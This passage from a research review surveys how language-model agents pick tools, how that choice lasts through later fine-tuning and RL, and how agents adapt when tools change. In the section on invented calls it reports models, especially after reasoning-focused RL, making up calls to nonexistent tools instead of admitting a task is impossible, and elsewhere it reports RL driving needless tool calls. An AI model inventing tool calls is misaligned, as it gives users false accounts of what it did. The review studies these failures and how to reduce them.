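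The evidence from models tuned for tool use is mixed. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, ToolACE-2-8B was the least sensitive of ten models to assertive tool descriptions. But xLAM-2-8B, a Llama model that Salesforce tuned for tool calling, picked the correct function on only 72.0% of 300 BFCL items when Chen scored the candidate names one by one. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 80.3% of the same items. When Chen used attention to choose between candidates with close scores, xLAM-2-8B's accuracy rose to 84.7%, so its tool training had not removed the kind of error that this method corrects.

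The 72.0% may overstate how often xLAM-2-8B picks the wrong tool in normal use. The model learned to write its calls in JSON, a structured data format, but the scoring procedure presents a bare tool name followed by an opening bracket. This unfamiliar form could lower the scores of good choices. Chen's test of free writing can't settle this, because the program that read the calls missed many that were in JSON.

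## Whether trained preferences last and what they cost

After an agent has learned to use its tools, their names and formats can change, earlier results can go out of date in a conversation that runs for days, and developers can keep training the model for other purposes. Training can also cause problems that a test of tool choice doesn't detect, such as calls to tools that don't exist.

### Calling a tool again as time passes

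If a user asks how late a train is, the agent should look it up again when the user repeats the question three hours later, but it can repeat its answer after three seconds. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this decision with a dataset called TicToc, which contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result could answer if it were still current.

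Every conversation comes in three versions with different time gaps before the last question. For fast-changing information such as stock orders, the gaps are about 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours. For slow-changing information such as baggage rules, they are about 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 of the 5,592 versions on which the judges clearly favoured one choice.

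The score, called the normalised alignment rate, is the average of two percentages: how often the model calls a tool when people want a call, and how often it answers directly when they don't. A model that always calls a tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted a call. Stating the elapsed time directly raised a few models' scores by 1 to 4 points but didn't help most of them, so calculating the elapsed time isn't the main obstacle. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may use the number of messages as a rough sign of how old a result is.

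A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules substantially helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Cheng and colleagues then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios. When they tested the models on the other 26, alignment had risen sharply for all five.

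Their version of DPO subtracts an extra term from the improvement in the margin between calling and answering:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta - \delta), \qquad \delta = |S - 1.5|$$

Here Δ is the improvement in the margin, and S is the average human judgement on a scale from 0 (direct answer) to 3 (tool call). When the judges agree completely, δ is 1.5, so with β at 0.1 the margin must improve by 15 before the loss falls to 0.693, where ordinary DPO starts. This encourages large margins, which should make the decision harder to overturn, but the study measures only the decisions.

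The models may have learned a simpler rule than the one people use. In every scenario, the longest gap is at least an hour and the shortest is at most six minutes. A model that called a tool whenever more than an hour had passed would therefore get many cases right without judging how fast the information changes. The new scenarios also used the same timestamp format. The test covers whether to call a tool again, not which of several tools to call.

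### How later training changes tool use

Fine-tuning a model on new tools can erase what it has learned about earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In an early demonstration, *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) split 50 tools into four batches and trained a Llama model on one batch after another. The table shows how often the model's calls to the first batch of tools were correct after each round.

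| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tools only | 80.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New tools plus 10% of the earlier examples | 80.6% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 65.0% |

Rehearsal, which means mixing old examples into the training, prevented most of the loss. After four rounds, the model trained with rehearsal was correct on 72.8% of all requests, compared with 74.1% for a model that had learned all the tools at once. But accuracy on the first batch still declined in every round.

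The collapse to zero happened partly because the prompt contained no tool definitions. The model had to recall each tool's name and arguments from its weights, whereas most agents can read them in the prompt. *TInR* (2026) also trains tools into the weights but lets the model refer to documentation before it fills in the arguments. In that setup, rewriting tool names and descriptions lowered accuracy only from 61.3% to 58.3%, though adding tools still required more training.

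*Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (2026) measures the choice of tool more directly, by counting correct names separately from correct calls. With ordinary fine-tuning on four sets of tools in turn, name accuracy on the first set fell from about 87% just after the model learned it to 64.3% after the fourth. When the training examples included each task's trajectory (its sequence of steps), final name accuracy averaged 74.3% over the four sets, compared with 66.6% without it. However, the model named the newest tools correctly less often and made more formatting errors. The longer prompts may also have made the right tool easier to identify, so the improvement may not come from better retention.

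Training a model on its own output instead of an expert's seems to reduce forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The student writes a response from the request alone. The teacher also gets an expert's solution, and training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. With the solution in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B made the right tool call in 100% of cases, compared with 42% without it.

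The researchers then trained one model on tool calls, then science questions, then medical questions. With self-distillation, it kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, whereas with SFT its performance on each task fell once training moved to the next. The model was given the tool definitions in this experiment, so SFT can damage tool use even when there is nothing to memorise. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the science questions, a 3B model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT.

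A likely reason for the better retention is that matching the teacher requires smaller changes to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the teacher's output probabilities diverged from the original model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this divergence predicts forgetting, and that RL causes less forgetting than SFT for the same gain on a new task. Tool calling was one of the new tasks, so the result shows how learning to use tools affects other abilities, but not whether tool use survives later training.

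RL doesn't always preserve tool use either. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) tested SFT, GRPO and a method that uses a training curriculum on workflows that a model had to recall without documentation. Just after learning a skill, the model produced exactly the right workflow 77% of the time with SFT and 84% with GRPO. All three methods led to catastrophic forgetting when the model then learned another skill.

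Small changes can also add up, so *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) limits each step of self-distillation and adds a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model. In tests of general abilities, this kept 73% of scores within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. Such a penalty has a drawback when the new task is unfamiliar, as Liu and colleagues found with schema discovery.

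### Tool use that reinforcement learning removes

Tool use can drop after further training for reasons other than forgetting. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a 7B vision-language model two tools, one to zoom in on images and one to run code. They fine-tuned three copies on 2,000 examples each, with about the same total amount of text. The examples that used tools had one call each for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

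| Calls per SFT example with tools | Used a tool before RL | Used a tool after RL | Accuracy after RL, tools available | Accuracy after RL, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

After RL, the model that had seen the most tool calls almost stopped making them. Before RL, it answered 43.5% of questions correctly with tools available and 63.5% without, so its tool use was greatly reducing its accuracy. RL mostly taught it to avoid tools, which is sensible if the aim is correct answers.

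Hu and colleagues describe this with an idealised equation for a single question. I is the share of attempts that use a tool, C is the success rate of those attempts, and D is the success rate of the others:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

If half the attempts use a tool, and they succeed 30% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time, the share of attempts using the tool changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 - 0.6) = -0.075, so tool use declines. If the two success rates were swapped, it would grow at the same speed. The equation treats each question separately, whereas a real model applies what it learns from one question to others. It still explains why the number of demonstrated calls doesn't determine how many remain.

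The examples also differed in how much the model reasoned before each call, from an average of 623 tokens in the one-call set to 161 in the set with four or more. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took the set with the most calls and kept the 320 examples with the longest average reasoning before a call, repeating them to keep the total amount of training text about the same. Accuracy after RL rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. But training on 320 random examples, matched to the selected ones in source, tool, number of calls and length, raised it to 68.4%, so more than half of the gain came from the mix of examples. Differences between training runs could explain the remaining 1.4 points.

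Cutting the middle of the reasoning from a similar set of examples lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself helps. The selected examples also made the remaining calls more useful. Having tools available raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. On a set of visual maths problems, a language model judged both the tool and its arguments suitable in 35.5% of calls, up from 21.5%. But on questions about charts, the agent used tools in 0.6% of attempts, down from 2.2%. How often such an agent still calls tools would therefore be a poor measure of retention.

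### When a preference should change

A learned preference for a tool causes errors if it persists after the tool stops being useful. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent schedules meetings over 90 turns with three groups of equivalent tools, and only one group works at a time. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. The tool definitions stay the same, and the agent finds out about a change only when a call fails. Ye saved the state of each session before the later changes and continued it in several ways, including a control with no change.

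The first three columns of figures show how often the agent completed a turn after the second possible change. Completing a turn required at least one call to a working tool. The last two columns show a stricter score, which multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. For example, an agent that sends 60% of its calls to that group after one change and 50% after the next scores 0.30.

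| Model | No change | Return to an earlier group | Change to a group that had never worked | Score, usual prompt | Score, adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Ye distinguishes two patterns. In concentration, an agent settles on one group and keeps calling it after it stops working, as DeepSeek did in some sessions. In retention, it calls the working group along with others, as GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 wasted calls but rarely missed the working tools, which explains why it completed most turns despite a low score. In a real application, the extra calls might be worth making to protect against failures, or they might be too slow and expensive.

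The adaptive prompt told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. It greatly helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek but barely helped the other two. With MiMo, when the working group was new, the share of turns without a call to it even rose, from 34% to 44%.

The tool descriptions also affected how firmly an agent settled on one service. In a related test with five cloud storage services, GPT-5.5 called 5 tool groups per turn when the services were described as complementary parts of one service, and about 1.2 when they were described as competing providers. Gemini dropped from 3.5 groups to 1.2, but it mostly settled on a service that wasn't working.

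These preferences formed within a session, from a record of calls and results that stayed in the prompt, without any change to the weights. A preference trained into the weights could be harder to override. Ye suggests training the models that ignored the prompt, but the training would have to reward switching when a tool fails. Training an agent to favour one tool would make the problem worse.

### Invented calls

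Teaching a model to reason before it acts can make it call tools that don't exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B on requests written for 296 tools, withholding the tool each request needed. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say the task was impossible. The last column gives the reward on ordinary tool tasks, a measure of how useful the model is.

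| Version | Invented a tool when it had none | Misused or invented a tool when it had an irrelevant one | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL, calling tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL, reasoning before each call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a prompt forbidding unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

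The two kinds of RL differed only in whether the model had to reason first, which points to reasoning as the cause. But the model without reasoning also learned less, which might explain its smaller side effects. Relative to the reward gained, invented calls still rose about twice as fast with reasoning (2.4 points per 0.01 of reward, compared with 1.1). RL on school arithmetic, without tools, also increased invented calls, so practice at calling tools can't be the only cause.

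The 100% in the second test is less convincing. Its prompt told the reasoning models to think and then make a function call, so the models may have made some of those calls only because they were told to. The first test didn't have this problem, but newer models did much better on it. Qwen3-8B invented tools in 4.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests.

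DPO used two kinds of pairs. When the tool was missing, the model admitted this in the preferred response and made up a call in the rejected one. When the tool was available, the model called it in the preferred response and refused in the rejected one. Training on these pairs reversed about 62% of the increase in invented calls in the first test, but it also removed nearly half of the reward that RL had added. Yin and colleagues conclude that reliability and usefulness trade off under current methods, though their results show this for only one set of pairs and one model. Stopping the RL earlier might have given a similar compromise without DPO, but the paper's comparison of repairs doesn't include that option.

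### Unnecessary calls

Rewarding only the final answer can also lead a model to call tools more often than it needs to. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems with a Python program. When they rewarded only correctness, Qwen2.5-7B's average number of tool-call rounds on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

This looks like the opposite of the result in *PRIOR*, where the same kind of reward nearly eliminated tool use. The equation above can account for both. Code often helps with difficult arithmetic, so attempts that use it succeed more often and RL reinforces them. In the image tasks, many tool calls led to wrong answers. A reward for results neither favours tool calls in themselves nor discourages harmless ones.

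Zeng and colleagues continued training but deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, which was 1 before the deduction. A wrong answer earned -1. A first call was therefore worth making if it raised the chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points, or less on questions that the model usually got wrong. Averaged over three sets of problems, the deduction cut rounds of calls from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7B model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32B model. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger one. Most of the extra calls had evidently been unnecessary, and a small change to the reward was enough to stop them.

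DPO also reduced tool calls. The researchers paired correct solutions that used few calls with attempts at the same problem that used many. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had already had RL, and accuracy rose by 1 and 3 points. The training problems were school arithmetic, and on similar problems ReTool-32B's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5. On a much harder competition from 2025 they fell only from 3.1 to 2.5, which would be expected if the model has learned to save its calls for problems that need them.

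It is less clear how much unnecessary calls hurt accuracy. Zeng and colleagues classed a question as simple for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least half of eight attempts without tools. Giving the models tools lowered accuracy on these questions by 3 to 14 points on average, depending on the type of model. If the same eight attempts were used both to pick the simple questions and to measure accuracy without tools, lucky answers inflated that accuracy, and some of the drop would appear even if tools had no effect. A second analysis used 1,024 attempts per question, so luck would have had little effect. On questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, it still averaged 2.2 calls per question when given tools, and its accuracy was often lower.

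### Which tests are missing

Prompt changes and training have faced different tests of durability. The table covers the main studies in this and earlier sections.

| What changes | Evidence on prompt changes | Evidence on training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The best example order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another | Gains often carry over to new requests, less reliably to new sources |
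| Tool order | Removing praise helped on average across both orders of two tools | One model trained with near-duplicate tools came to rely on position |
| Tools and formats | Instructions written for one schema at a time, with mixed results | Gains carry over to familiar kinds of change, much less to new ones |
| Time since the last call | Little effect on most of 18 models | Large gains for five models in new scenarios |
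| A tool that stops working mid-session | Large gains for two of four models | No direct test |
| Later training | One instruction, tried only after the training | Losses after SFT and RL, which rehearsal or self-distillation can reduce |

DeepSeek's unannounced update changed which tools its model picked from identical prompts, so a description or instruction that works today may not work after the next release. The biggest gap in the evidence on prompts is in the last row, because none of these studies applied a prompt repair, updated the model and measured the repair again. Developers can test this themselves by keeping a set of requests with known correct tools and rerunning it after each update.

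The missing experiment on training would take a model that has learned to choose correctly between similar tools, such as `get_weather` and `get_forecast`, and train it further on something unrelated, such as coding. It would then measure the model's choices again with the tool definitions still in the prompt. Existing studies of later training come close, but they measure correct names, whole workflows or the frequency of calls. None tracks the selection margin, which could shrink before accuracy falls.
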